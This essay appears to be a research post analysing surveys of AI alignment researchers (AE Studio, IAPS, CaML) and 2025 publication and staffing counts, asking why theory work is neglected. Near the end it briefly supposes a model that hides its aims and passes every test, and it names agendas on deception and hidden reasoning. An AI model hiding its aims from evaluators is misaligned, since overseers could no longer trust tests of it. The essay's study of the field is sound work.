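The sharpest criticism of AE Studio's sample came from a commenter who started the survey, found it long and gave up. The commenter expected people with busy jobs to do the same, leaving a sample that was mostly junior and often not fully employed. The commenter also thought that a little-known company would put people off, and that many of the "organisation leaders" in the data probably ran small or informal groups.

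AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had some form of funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and they came from many organisations. It added that the commenter's expectations while filling in the form were not evidence about who eventually completed it. That objection is fair, but the facts about funding, experience and affiliation show less than AE Studio suggested.

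The funding figure shows that most respondents were not hobbyists, but not that they had permanent or senior jobs, since a trainee on a three-month stipend also has funding. Of the 93 eligible respondents, 63 gave their $40 to AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train newcomers. They had only a few organisations to choose from, but their choice suggests that many knew these programmes well and may not have had permanent or senior jobs.

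The figure for experience seems less convincing given that only about 40% of respondents to the same survey had been involved for two years or more. If the field grew by 21% a year and nobody left, 68% of researchers (1 ÷ 1.21²) would have been there two years earlier. For that share to be 40%, about a quarter of researchers would have to leave each year, or the field would have to grow by nearly 60% a year. Turnover may well be high in a field with so many short fellowships, and growth may have sped up after the release of ChatGPT. Still, the commenter was probably right that the sample was more junior than the field.

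The employer list contains 24 organisations, each with at least one respondent, so it may cover as few as 24 of the 125 people. Three of the 24 are training programmes. Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute are missing, although together they had 80 full-time equivalents in 2025, about 13% of the field, according to the growth analysis. Some of their staff may have taken part without naming an employer.

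AE Studio made a better argument in the write-up itself. It had tried stricter rules about whom to include and found that the main results did not change. This test should have revealed a large effect of seniority, but it can miss a moderate one. With 50 respondents on one side of the two-year line and 75 on the other, the share who agree with a statement has to differ between the groups by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. Stricter rules also can't account for people who never opened the form, and senior researchers who answer surveys on LessWrong may differ from those who don't.

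The likely direction of the bias matters more here than its size. AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through LessWrong and the EA Forum, where much conceptual research appears, and it had publicly declared its interest in neglected approaches. Both facts should have attracted people who favoured theory, yet respondents still rated theory last. Junior researchers looking for work might instead favour the skills that employers want, but recruitment is probably not the only reason for the low rating. Selection bias is more likely to have affected the finding that current agendas cover the space of approaches badly, because people who think so have more reason to fill in a form from a company that is looking for new ones.

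A later set of polls shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports polls from 2026 by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. CaML put the same statements to a panel of 14 researchers and to readers of the EA Forum. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) is more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2. With only 14 people and views this scattered, the panel's average could easily differ by a point from that of the wider group it was drawn from, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 2.4.

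CaML had described the panel as "core researchers". A commenter replied that about half of its members seemed to work mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and that this was not true of core alignment researchers in general. CaML accepted the point. If CaML had published only the panel's answers, readers might have concluded that alignment researchers favoured moving effort towards s-risks, when the result mostly reflected who was on the panel.

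### Experts who rate their own field

The IAPS response rate is low even for this kind of survey. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with the 15% response rate of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The first survey in that series, in 2016, had a 21% response rate.

When the response rate is low, the people who didn't answer could change the result a lot. O'Brien and colleagues call it a strong signal that 52 of their 53 respondents rated at least one research direction as both important and tractable. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 462 people would have done so, to almost 100%, if all of them would have. The true share is surely nearer the top of that range, but largely because most of those invited had published on one of the areas, and researchers usually leave a subject they think is hopeless.

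O'Brien and colleagues were aware of this problem and hoped that having everyone rate their own specialism would at least spread the bias evenly. That would protect the ranking only if researchers in every field favoured their own work equally. Embedded agency, for example, ranked 59th of 76 areas. Correcting for uneven bias would drop it to 73rd if its raters were half a point more generous than everyone else on both questions, or lift it to 32nd if they were half a point harsher.

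Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, because the answers were anonymous and O'Brien and colleagues did not record each person's field in enough detail. They recommend doing so next time. They sent invitations fairly evenly across the categories, but the replies were uneven, even after they approached 45 more people in underrepresented categories. They suspect that the many machine learning academics who responded favoured topics popular in machine learning.

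### How one rating can move an area five places

"Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns" ranks first in the IAPS survey on the basis of very few ratings. Three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5, and four rated its tractability, with a mean of 4.25, so its promise score is 5 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of the three had answered "neutral" (3) instead of "strongly agree" (5), the mean importance would have been (5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 3 = 4.33 and the score 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.4. The area would then have ranked sixth, behind two kinds of dangerous-capability tests, tests for deception, the monitoring of AI agents and the detection of hidden capabilities.

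Areas with more raters have steadier ranks. Embedded agency had eleven raters and ranked 59th. If one of them had rated its importance two points higher, it would have ranked 56th, and two points lower would have put it 61st.

Having few raters makes the ranking least reliable in the middle of the table, where many areas have similar scores. The conceptual area "Justify value choices for alignment" came 37th with a score of 14.00 from four raters. If answers to each question have a standard deviation of about one point, which is between the values O'Brien and colleagues found for the areas with the most and least agreement, the standard error of each mean is 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5. The standard error of the score, which is the product of the two means, is then about 0.5 × √(3.5² + 4²) = 2.7. A rough 95% interval runs from about 9 to 19, which would cover every place from 5th to 68th.

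Larger differences do exceed the margin of error. The detection of hidden capabilities scored 18.59 with sixteen raters, 7.6 points above embedded agency. The published variances imply a margin of error on that difference of at most about 4 points, or 6 if the raters who found an area important also tended to find it tractable. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that specialists in evaluation thought better of this work than specialists in theory thought of embedded agency, but not that embedded agency is less promising than the 58th area and more promising than the 60th.

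O'Brien and colleagues state that an area had to average at least 4 on both questions to make their list of the "15 most promising research directions", but two of the 15 averaged below 4 on at least one question.

| Place in the ranking | Area | Importance | Tractability | Meets the stated rule? | On the published list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | No | Yes |
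| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of language model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | No | Yes |
| 16 | Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 4.00 | 4.25 | Yes | No |
| 19 | Pluralistic value alignment | 4.00 | 4.00 | Yes | No |

Exactly 15 areas meet the rule, but the published list mistakenly contains the 15 highest-scoring areas instead, so it omits two that qualify. The choice of the last area was arbitrary, because the areas in 15th and 16th place both scored 17.00. One of the omitted areas, on transparency and communication between agents, overlaps with decision theory. The other, on aligning AI with people whose values differ, is at least partly a conceptual problem. A funder who read only the short list would therefore have got a slightly more empirical picture than the experts gave.

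### One box for theory

The IAPS results suggest that AE Studio's single rating for theory can mask large differences between areas, since the twelve areas closest to theory scored from 4.67 to 15.50. A single "theory" area with their average score, about 10, would rank 64th. The six areas in the IAPS theory category average 10.7, and the three that concern the mathematics of training average only 5.9. Researchers who agreed about every one of these areas could still have given AE Studio different ratings for theory, depending on which areas came to mind.

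The category for evaluations and interpretability is just as mixed. It would include tests for deception, which came 3rd in the IAPS ranking, and analysis of the features and circuits inside a model, which came 60th, six places below formal verification. AE Studio's ranking reverses the order of those last two, because circuit analysis shares first place with everything else in its category while formal verification shares last place.

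Coarse categories also limit what respondents can say about neglect. Someone might believe that decision theory has enough people but that hardly anyone is working out what it means for a model to believe something. If the survey has only one category for theory, the two views cancel out and the respondent answers "neutral".

### Two years, $10 million and 100 lives

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that the tractability question puts slow research at a disadvantage, which can be large. Two research programmes might both eventually prevent the same harm, though one produces useful measurements every few months and the other spends six years finding the right definitions before making quick progress. Even someone who knew this in advance would have to disagree that $10 million would bring "significant, measurable advancements" in the second programme within two years. If both scored 4.5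 for importance, and the first scored 4 for tractability and the second 2, their promise scores would be 18 and 9, which would place them 10th and 67th.

The sum of money, by contrast, favors smaller fields. At $200,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would pay for 25 people for two years. That would more than triple a field of ten people but add only a tenth to a field of 250. A respondent who thought about current staffing should therefore have rated the smaller field higher, unless it had nobody to supervise the newcomers.

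The importance question has a less obvious effect, because it doesn't distinguish between outcomes above its threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. An industrial accident could pass that threshold, and so would human extinction. Raters who were sure that solving a problem would prevent either one should strongly agree, and they could not give a higher answer for extinction. Some theorists justify their work by saying that it addresses the most extreme risks from systems much more capable than today's. On this scale, that work can score no higher than the 5 that a rater might give to preventing a serious cyberattack.

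### Counting neglect twice

The IAPS ranking has no column for neglectedness. Adding one, for example by dividing each promise score by the number of people already in the area, would count neglectedness twice for respondents who took the tractability question literally, because they had already allowed for current funding.

Suppose two approaches are equally important and respond equally well to a given percentage increase in resources, but one has four times the budget of the other. An extra dollar is a four times larger percentage increase for the smaller approach, so it does four times as much good there. If a rater's answers already reflect this and an analyst then divides by the budgets, the smaller approach comes out 4 × 4 = 16 times better rather than 4 times.

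Leaving the column out can also be wrong, because some raters may have ignored current funding and simply judged how hard the problems were.

### Why a score of 20 is not twice a score of 10

Multiplying importance by tractability makes sense when both are quantities with a true zero, such as lives saved or the share of a problem solved. A Likert rating is only a position in an ordered list. O'Brien and colleagues coded "agree" as 4 and "disagree" as 2, which puts the answers in the right order but doesn't mean that "agree" expresses twice as much agreement.

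They could just as well have numbered the answers from 0 to 4, or from −2 to +2 as AE Studio did. That would have changed the products considerably without changing any rater's answer.

| Area | Answers numbered 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 13.00 | 2.50 |
| Embedded agency | 10.96 | 5.32 | 0.05 |
| Loss landscape analysis | 4.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

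The top area looks about twice as promising as embedded agency with the published numbering, almost two and a half times as promising with the second, and fifty times as promising with the third. The third numbering also puts loss landscape analysis, which came last in the survey, above embedded agency, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Nobody would choose the third numbering for this purpose, but the milder distortions in the other two columns also arise because the zero point is arbitrary.

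The ranking of areas is more robust than the ratios between their scores. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 moves most areas by only a few places, mainly by lowering those with one high and one low mean. Readers can use the scores to sort areas into rough groups, but the scores don't show that one area deserves twice as much money as another.

### Two ways to ask about the same future

Neither AE Studio nor O'Brien and colleagues tested whether other wording would have changed their results, but surveys about the future of AI give some idea of how large such effects can be among technical experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, whose 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers asked some respondents when unaided machines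 would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when the same would be true of every *occupation*.

Each respondent linked three dates to three probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too, yet the date for occupations is almost 70 years later. Earlier surveys found the same kind of gap. It was even larger in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, gives 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

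Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and they caution that framing may not fully explain it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

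The question about tasks alone gives a cleaner comparison, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms that used the same definition. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated the number of years. The other half saw fixed periods, such as 20 years, and estimated the probability. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

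These numbers show that expertise gives little protection against the effects of wording, even on a subject that respondents work on every day, but the numbers themselves do not carry over to ratings of research areas, which involve no dates. O'Brien and colleagues could have measured the effect in their survey by asking a random half of respondents about $10 million over two years and the other half about, say, $50 million over ten. If theory had scored much better in the second group, that would show that its low tractability scores were partly due to the deadline.

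Forum readers also seem to have interpreted the word "neglected" differently. CaML's statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering divided them more than any other in the set. Judging by the comments, people who agreed were comparing the attention it gets with the amount of suffering at stake, while people who disagreed were comparing that attention with how much the general public cares. Both groups could have held the same beliefs about who works on what.

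CaML had tried to prevent such confusion with footnotes, clarifying in one that a question was about "where the next dollar is best spent" and not about overall importance. One invited respondent still declined to take part, because his answers could have ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. He suggested making every statement as precise as the questions on a forecasting site, but accepted that fewer people would then answer. Another person said they had changed an answer considerably after reading a comment that explained what a question meant.

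### A question that would measure neglect

A survey could avoid many of these problems by asking people to divide a fixed total. The question might have four parts:

1. Suppose that all the alignment research in the world adds up to 100 units of effort. How do you think those units are divided among these categories now?
2. How should the same 100 units be divided?
3. If the field gained five more units next year, where should they go?
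4. In which category do you do most of your own work?

The categories would need short definitions and examples. Theory would need separate categories for agent foundations, learning theory, formal verification and conceptual work on ideas such as deception.

Respondents can rate every approach as promising, but a fixed total of 100 units forces them to choose, because giving more to one approach leaves less for the others. The first two parts together also distinguish between people who would give the same rating. For example, two researchers might both call agent foundations "somewhat unpromising". If one thinks it has 15 units and should have 5, and the other thinks it has 2 and should have 6, only the second considers it neglected.

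The first part also matters because people may be wrong about the present. If respondents believe that agent foundations has 10 units and should have 10, but an inventory shows that it has 3, they do not think it is neglected, although it is by their own standards. An analyst should report both the gap between the two answers and the gap between the second answer and the best available count.

The third part is there because the ideal division does not determine where the next person should go. Someone might want agent foundations to have 10 units eventually but none of the next five.

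If a survey records each respondent's research area, analysts can check whether people favour their own area and can correct for an unbalanced sample. Suppose that theorists make up 10% of alignment researchers and want theory to have 30 units on average, while everyone else wants it to have 12. The average across all researchers is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 12 = 13.8. If theorists are more willing to answer and make up 30% of the sample, the raw average rises to 17.4. An analyst who knows each respondent's area can weight the two groups at 10% and 90% and recover 13.8.

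The number of respondents a survey needs depends on how much people disagree. If *s* is the standard deviation of the change they want in a category's share and *m* is the acceptable margin of error, a survey of a large population needs *n* = (1.96 × *s* ÷ *m*)² respondents for 95% confidence. In a small field of *N* people, the number falls to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) ÷ *N*). Nobody has measured *s*, so the table assumes it is 15 units. A pilot survey could check that assumption.

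| Margin of error | Very large population | Field of 600 | Field of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 units | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| ±3 units | 97 | 83 | 89 |
| ±2 units | 217 | 160 | 184 |

A margin of three units seems good enough for most purposes, and it requires fewer than 100 respondents whichever estimate of the field's size is right. AE Studio's survey had 125. Comparing theorists with everybody else is harder. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 units between two groups requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 10², or about 36 people in each group. If one researcher in ten is a theorist, a field of 600 has 60 theorists, and more than half of them would have to respond.

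These calculations assume a random sample, but the respondents volunteered. If 83 people out of 600 reply and the other 517 would give theory five units more than the respondents do, the survey's average will be too low by about 4.3 units, which is more than the margin of error. Recruiting more volunteers from the same forum would barely reduce this error. Drawing 200 names at random from staff lists and sending reminders until 120 people had answered would work better. If the remaining 80 differed from those 120 by the same five units, the error would be only two units.

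## Do researchers work on what they say is neglected?

Alignment researchers mostly work on the kinds of research they call promising. In 2025 they published far more on testing, interpreting and training language models than on theory, which AE Studio's respondents had rated least promising the year before. The same respondents thought current agendas covered the plausible approaches badly, yet few people work on anything unusual, which is harder to explain.

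### What the field published in 2025

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, compiled by Arb Research, gives the number of outputs for each agenda. These add up to 772 papers and posts, not counting another 54 listed under individual AI companies. The table also adds up the review's staff estimates, using the lowest and highest figures for each agenda.

| Category | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs | Estimated full-time staff |
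|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 29% | More than 800 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% | 384–934 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% | More than 360 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% | 14–73 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | 8% | 40–65 |
| Making AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 3% | 20–80 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% | 12–115 |

The *Theory*, *Black-box safety* and *Evals* pages of the review's website give the same counts for those categories. The largest agenda, a collection of attacks on current models, has 57 outputs, almost as many as the whole theory category.

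Some papers appear more than once. The editors list Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models, under two kinds of evaluation and again under Anthropic. But repeats can't explain theory's small share, because almost half of the other 707 listings would have to be duplicates for theory to make up 15% of the total.

How theory is defined matters more. Earlier editions counted guaranteed-safe AI and the game theory of many AI systems as theory, and adding them back brings the total to 82 outputs, or 11%. A generous count might also include developmental interpretability, which rests on a mathematical theory of learning, and three multi-agent agendas about what human values are or what researchers should align. That brings the total to 125 outputs, or 16%, still well below interpretability.

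The staff estimates are rough, and the editors give none for agent foundations, although they name eight people who work on it. Even so, interpretability has about five times as many people as theory if we take its lowest estimate and theory's highest, and more than sixty times as many if we take its highest and theory's lowest.

Theory probably accounts for a smaller share of researchers than of outputs. The eight theory agendas with a staff estimate produced between 0.8 and 3.9 listed outputs per person, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for interpretability. This doesn't necessarily mean theorists are more productive, because a forum post counts as much as a paper that took a large team most of a year, and the editors' search may have missed more experimental papers than theoretical posts.

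### Counting people instead of papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assigns each organisation to a single category, so its staff counts can be compared with what researchers say is neglected. Agent foundations and other theory have 12 of roughly 620 full-time staff, or about 2%. Five work at Dovetail Research, four at ARC, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. Interpretability has about 120 people and evaluations have 100.

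The count of twelve for theory is too low. It puts all 50 technical staff at AISI under evaluations, although the Shallow Review estimates that five to ten people, mainly at AISI, work on asymptotic guarantees. It also leaves out some independent theorists, such as John Wentworth and Abram Demski. Adding ten people from AISI and ten independents would bring theory to about 5% of the field.

The figure is low in large part because MIRI left the field. The author lists MIRI with ten people in agent foundations and records that its technical research ended in 2024. Including them would raise the category from 12 people to 22.

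An academic commented that the analysis counts staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and misses many university researchers who do similar work under other names. The commenter suggested looking at Chinese research institutes in particular. Counting these researchers would make the field larger, but it is hard to say how it would change theory's share. Most of them probably run experiments, but mathematicians who study learning, games or verification are also less likely than a start-up to call their work AI safety.

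The two sources differ on the size of the whole field, but theory is a small minority in both. The lowest staff estimates in the Shallow Review add up to about 1,640 people, more than twice the growth analysis's total. The Shallow Review can count the same person under several agendas, and it includes more than 500 people who adjust models' outputs at AI companies. The growth analysis counts only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

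### What AI companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) found 80 relevant papers that the same three companies had published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. They added two approaches that academics and non-profits were exploring but that none of the companies' papers covered.

Companies may keep some research private, so Delaney and Guest also considered how much incentive companies had to pursue each approach. They identified three approaches with few or no papers and weak incentives: "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them), multi-agent safety, and safety by design, the only mainly theoretical one, which includes formal proofs about how a system will behave.

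The 2025 Shallow Review has the closest newer figures, which suggest that two of these gaps have narrowed. Model organisms are now a popular subject. Emergent misalignment had 17 outputs within a year of becoming an agenda, including work by OpenAI. The review lists Google DeepMind as a funder of four of the six multi-agent agendas, but it lists no AI company as a funder of guaranteed-safe AI or the other two safety-by-construction agendas. Companies appear to have moved into the neglected areas where they could run experiments on language models, and to have left the more mathematical one to governments and philanthropists.

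### Ratings and output mostly agree

The 2025 outputs fit fairly well into the four categories that AE Studio's respondents rated in early 2024. The table leaves out 70 outputs, mostly multi-agent work, that don't clearly fit any of the categories.

| AE Studio's category | Place by promise, 2024 | Outputs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding existing models | 1 | 385 |
| Controlling the AI | 2 | 210 |
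| Making the AI solve it | 3 | 37 |
| Theory work, including provable safety | 4 | 70 |

Researchers published most in the category they rated highest and next most in the one they rated second. Theory had almost twice as many outputs as making the AI solve it, although it was rated lower. The difference may come from forum posts that are quick to write, since the staff estimates for the two categories are similar. There is no evidence here that researchers privately admire theory but avoid doing it.

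The mismatch is clearer in interpretability. In the IAPS survey, ratings from people who knew the field put analysis of the features and circuits inside a model 60th of 76 areas. Yet the two agendas closest to it, sparse coding and reverse engineering, had 77 outputs in 2025, more than all of theory. The raters may have preferred other parts of interpretability and worked on those. Still, if output should follow expert ratings, there is a stronger case that circuit analysis has too many researchers than that theory has too few.

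Agreement between ratings and output also doesn't show which came first. Researchers may choose an area because they think it is promising, or they may come to think so because they have spent years working on it.

### Poor coverage and unusual work

People who think current agendas leave large gaps could work on something few others do, and the Shallow Review gives a rough idea of how many do. It lists 18 agendas with an estimated staff of ten or fewer, eight of them theoretical. The others include brain-like AI, hidden messages in models' reasoning, and how stories about AI affect AI systems. Together, the 18 agendas have about 50 to 160 full-time people, a small part of the field by any of the estimates above.

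No known survey links respondents' answers about neglect to their own work. AE Studio's public dataset comes closest, because it includes each respondent's answers and background details such as experience. An analyst could use it to compare newcomers with veterans, but not theorists with people who run experiments, because AE Studio's write-ups don't mention a question about what kind of research respondents did. The IAPS data don't allow that comparison either.

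If many researchers think coverage is poor but few work on small or unusual agendas, many of those who think coverage is poor must work on well-established agendas. The real percentages are uncertain, but suppose that 60% of researchers think coverage is poor and 10% work on small or unusual agendas. Even if everyone in that 10% thinks coverage is poor, another 50% of all researchers hold that view and work on something well established.

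Researchers who don't work on the approaches they call neglected aren't necessarily hypocritical. A researcher can believe the field needs ten more people working on unusual ideas without believing that she should be one of them.

### AE Studio as a test case

AE Studio has said what it thinks is neglected and has published its own work, so the two can be compared. Berg and colleagues expected the approaches they favoured to count as theory, but the Shallow Review classifies the company's programme as engineering.

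The company's three listed outputs support the editors' view. One describes training a language model to represent itself and others in similar ways, to try to make it less deceptive. Another uses ideas from mechanics to describe how a model's internal state changes as it produces text. The third is about the conditions under which models report having subjective experiences. All three are unusual and involve experiments on existing models.

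AE Studio may have used "theory" to mean anything speculative. Trying to copy the mechanisms of human empathy starts with a theory of empathy, even if it produces a new way to train a model. If the company used the word that way, it did the work it said it would but mislabeled it as theory.

AE Studio's methods also favour ideas that a team can test soon. By late 2026, it was offering engineers, managers and computing power to researchers so that they could "find out quickly which ones are real". It was looking for alignment methods that also make models more capable, and that combination is much easier to demonstrate with a working model than with a definition of agency. It had also begun to offer its technology to the US government, and a Pentagon procurement marketplace had assessed one of its systems as eligible for contracts.

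Skill explains these choices better than a lack of outside money, which can't be the reason because the editors list AE Studio as its own funder. AE Studio is a software company, and part of its programme is to lend engineers to theorists who need them. An estimated 15 people work there full-time on neglected approaches, more than the growth analysis counts in all of theory. They make alignment research more varied but add little mathematics or philosophy to it.

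### The cost of changing fields

A researcher's skills can make it sensible to leave a neglected area to others. Suppose an interpretability researcher thinks progress in theory is worth three times as much as equal progress in her own field, but expects she would make only a fifth as much progress there. If she switched, her contribution would fall to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of what it is now. She can therefore say that theory needs more people and stay in interpretability without contradicting herself.

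Evidence from other sciences suggests that such costs are large. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for research on particular topics, and found that it took substantial funding to persuade a scientist to work on even slightly different topics. However, the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

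Moving from training language models to agent foundations is a much larger step than the small changes Myers measured. A theorist doesn't need a new laboratory, so some of the difficulties biologists face don't apply. But learning the mathematics takes years, and a researcher who moves also gives up colleagues, a reputation and half-finished projects. AI systems that can write proofs may have made the mathematics less of an obstacle, although they help less with choosing a good question.

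People who have not yet specialised can take up a neglected approach more easily. If the field grows by 21% a year and nobody leaves, about one researcher in six is new each year (0.21 ÷ 1.21). Training programmes and first employers could therefore change the mix of approaches in the field within a few years without persuading any established researcher to move.

This explains why people stay in a field, but not why most of them entered an empirical one. Machine learning degrees and the jobs available afterwards are part of the reason.

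### Jobs and money

AI companies pay for much of the work on understanding models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists an AI company among the funders of nine of the 14 interpretability agendas. For theory, it lists only public bodies and philanthropies: AISI, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. Companies do employ some theorists, such as the Causal Incentives Working Group at Google DeepMind, but there are many more salaried jobs in empirical work. Most of the employers MATS interviewed wanted people who could run experiments quickly.

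Restrictions on funding can keep researchers from doing the work they think best, as a survey of scientists outside alignment shows. Fast Grants was a programme that began funding COVID-19 research in 2020. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, Collison, Cowen and Hsu (2021) reported that 78% of the recipients they surveyed would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. Most said their work would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others thought unlikely.

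If alignment researchers are in the same position, their publications are a poor guide to what they consider most valuable. The comparison is limited because the respondents were biomedical scientists who had just received an unusually flexible grant, and many depended on the NIH, whose reviewers tend to favour safe proposals. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and people who say they would take more risks don't always do so. Myers's results suggest that some would have stayed close to their old topics even with the money.

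Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers the Fast Grants question. A survey like AE Studio's would be a good place to ask it, especially with a follow-up about what they would work on instead. If many people in evaluations chose theory, funding would be limiting work on theory, but if they chose more ambitious evaluations, giving researchers more freedom would do little for theory.

Money also doesn't fully explain the ratings. Respondents could call theory promising without losing a salary or a grant, and AE Studio's survey was anonymous, yet they still rated theory lowest. Either they doubted its promise, or years of working in well-funded areas had shaped their opinions.

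### Quick results, publication and prestige

Emergent misalignment shows how quickly researchers will take up a new idea when they can test it. It wasn't an agenda in the 2024 Shallow Review. A year later the editors estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it full-time and wrote that it had "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". Anyone with access to a language model could repeat the original experiment, change one part of it and have a result within weeks. Research on tiling agents was also new to the list in 2025, but it had only four outputs, two of them by Demski.

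So researchers are willing to leave established agendas, at least for work that gives fast, clear feedback. This feedback is useful because an experiment can show researchers that an idea is wrong before they have spent two years on it, while a theorist may get no such warning. But favoring quick feedback also makes a neglected area more likely to stay neglected if research on it is slow.

Projects that give quick results are usually also easier to publish, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Publication matters most to students and junior researchers, who need something to show their next employer. These counts leave out anyone whose work on a neglected question has not yet become a paper or a post.

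Of these explanations, prestige has the least direct evidence. Berg and colleagues suspected that it drew people towards interpretability and evaluations, and perhaps the best example of this is sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. Sparse coding had 44 outputs in 2025, more than any other interpretability agenda, even though Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that year that it was giving the method lower priority after disappointing results. The editors describe sparse coding's funders as "everyone, roughly".

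Fashion could explain why so many people continued, but there are less cynical explanations. Researchers had probably begun many of the 2025 papers before the disappointing results came out. Several of the 44 outputs also test whether the method works at all, and in one, two runs on the same data found different features. Researchers who were only following fashion would be less likely to publish so much criticism of the method.

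### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how minds form concepts, accused the field of streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy to work on. He thinks this is worse than choosing them because of ordinary career pressures. He had once hoped that the field would settle on a productive common approach and then progress much faster, but by the end of 2024 he called that hope "basically dead".

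Wentworth argued that researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because solving them is likely to decide whether humanity survives advanced AI. In his view, this is partly because people who have no idea how to begin on a hard problem find reasons to do something more manageable. He also saw a selection effect. Researchers who choose easy problems have results to show, which bring in money, status and new recruits. Work on hard problems often produces nothing to show for years, and many of the people doing it leave.

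Selection can change a field greatly without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 50 people work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and the first group grows by 5% a year while the second grows by 30%. After ten years the groups have about 81 and 689 people, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from half to about a tenth. Most researchers surveyed at that point would sincerely believe in their work.

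If Wentworth is right, the agreement between AE Studio's ratings and the field's output doesn't show that the popular work is good, because selection would produce that agreement either way. But the same numbers would also appear if researchers had tried both kinds of problem and found one more fruitful. Distinguishing these explanations requires judging whether the popular research addresses the problems that matter, which the counts don't measure. Wentworth also has a stake in the answer, since the editors list his own agenda under theory.

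One commenter on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* put more weight on history. The commenter pointed out that MIRI had developed and promoted agent foundations, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The commenter thought this was a mistake because any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations. The growth analysis is consistent with this account, at least in that theory depended heavily on one organisation. When so few people work in an area, others can easily dismiss the whole idea because one group's plan failed.

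Others think researchers avoid theory for good reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), wrote that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expected the same of alignment. He was therefore sceptical of ARC's attempt to develop a mathematical account of how networks behave, though he respected its founder, Paul Christiano. He thought hardly anyone was working seriously on alignment, but he still considered theory the wrong approach.

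The history of deep learning is relevant evidence, but it may not carry over to alignment. Researchers who want a more capable model can try a hundred changes and keep the one that scores best, because failures are easy to see and have minor consequences. But a model that hides its aims might pass every test, and researchers would then keep the wrong changes. How much this matters depends on whether dangerous systems will fail visibly before they can do serious harm, which is one of the main disagreements between Wentworth and his critics.

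Work under the streetlight can also be valuable for reasons unrelated to the hardest problems. Showing that a model will deceive its users may not help align a superintelligent system, but it can persuade a government to take the risk seriously. Research on debate between AI systems combines theory with experiments and doesn't fit neatly on either side of Wentworth's division.

Following researchers over time would give better evidence of whether selection or honest learning explains the decline in theory work. If people leave theory for evaluation jobs while still believing that theory matters more, money and the need for results explain the move. If they leave because they now think theory doesn't work, the decline looks more like researchers learning from experience. A training programme could find out by asking its former theory students, a few years later, what they work on and what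 they would work on if pay and prospects were the same.
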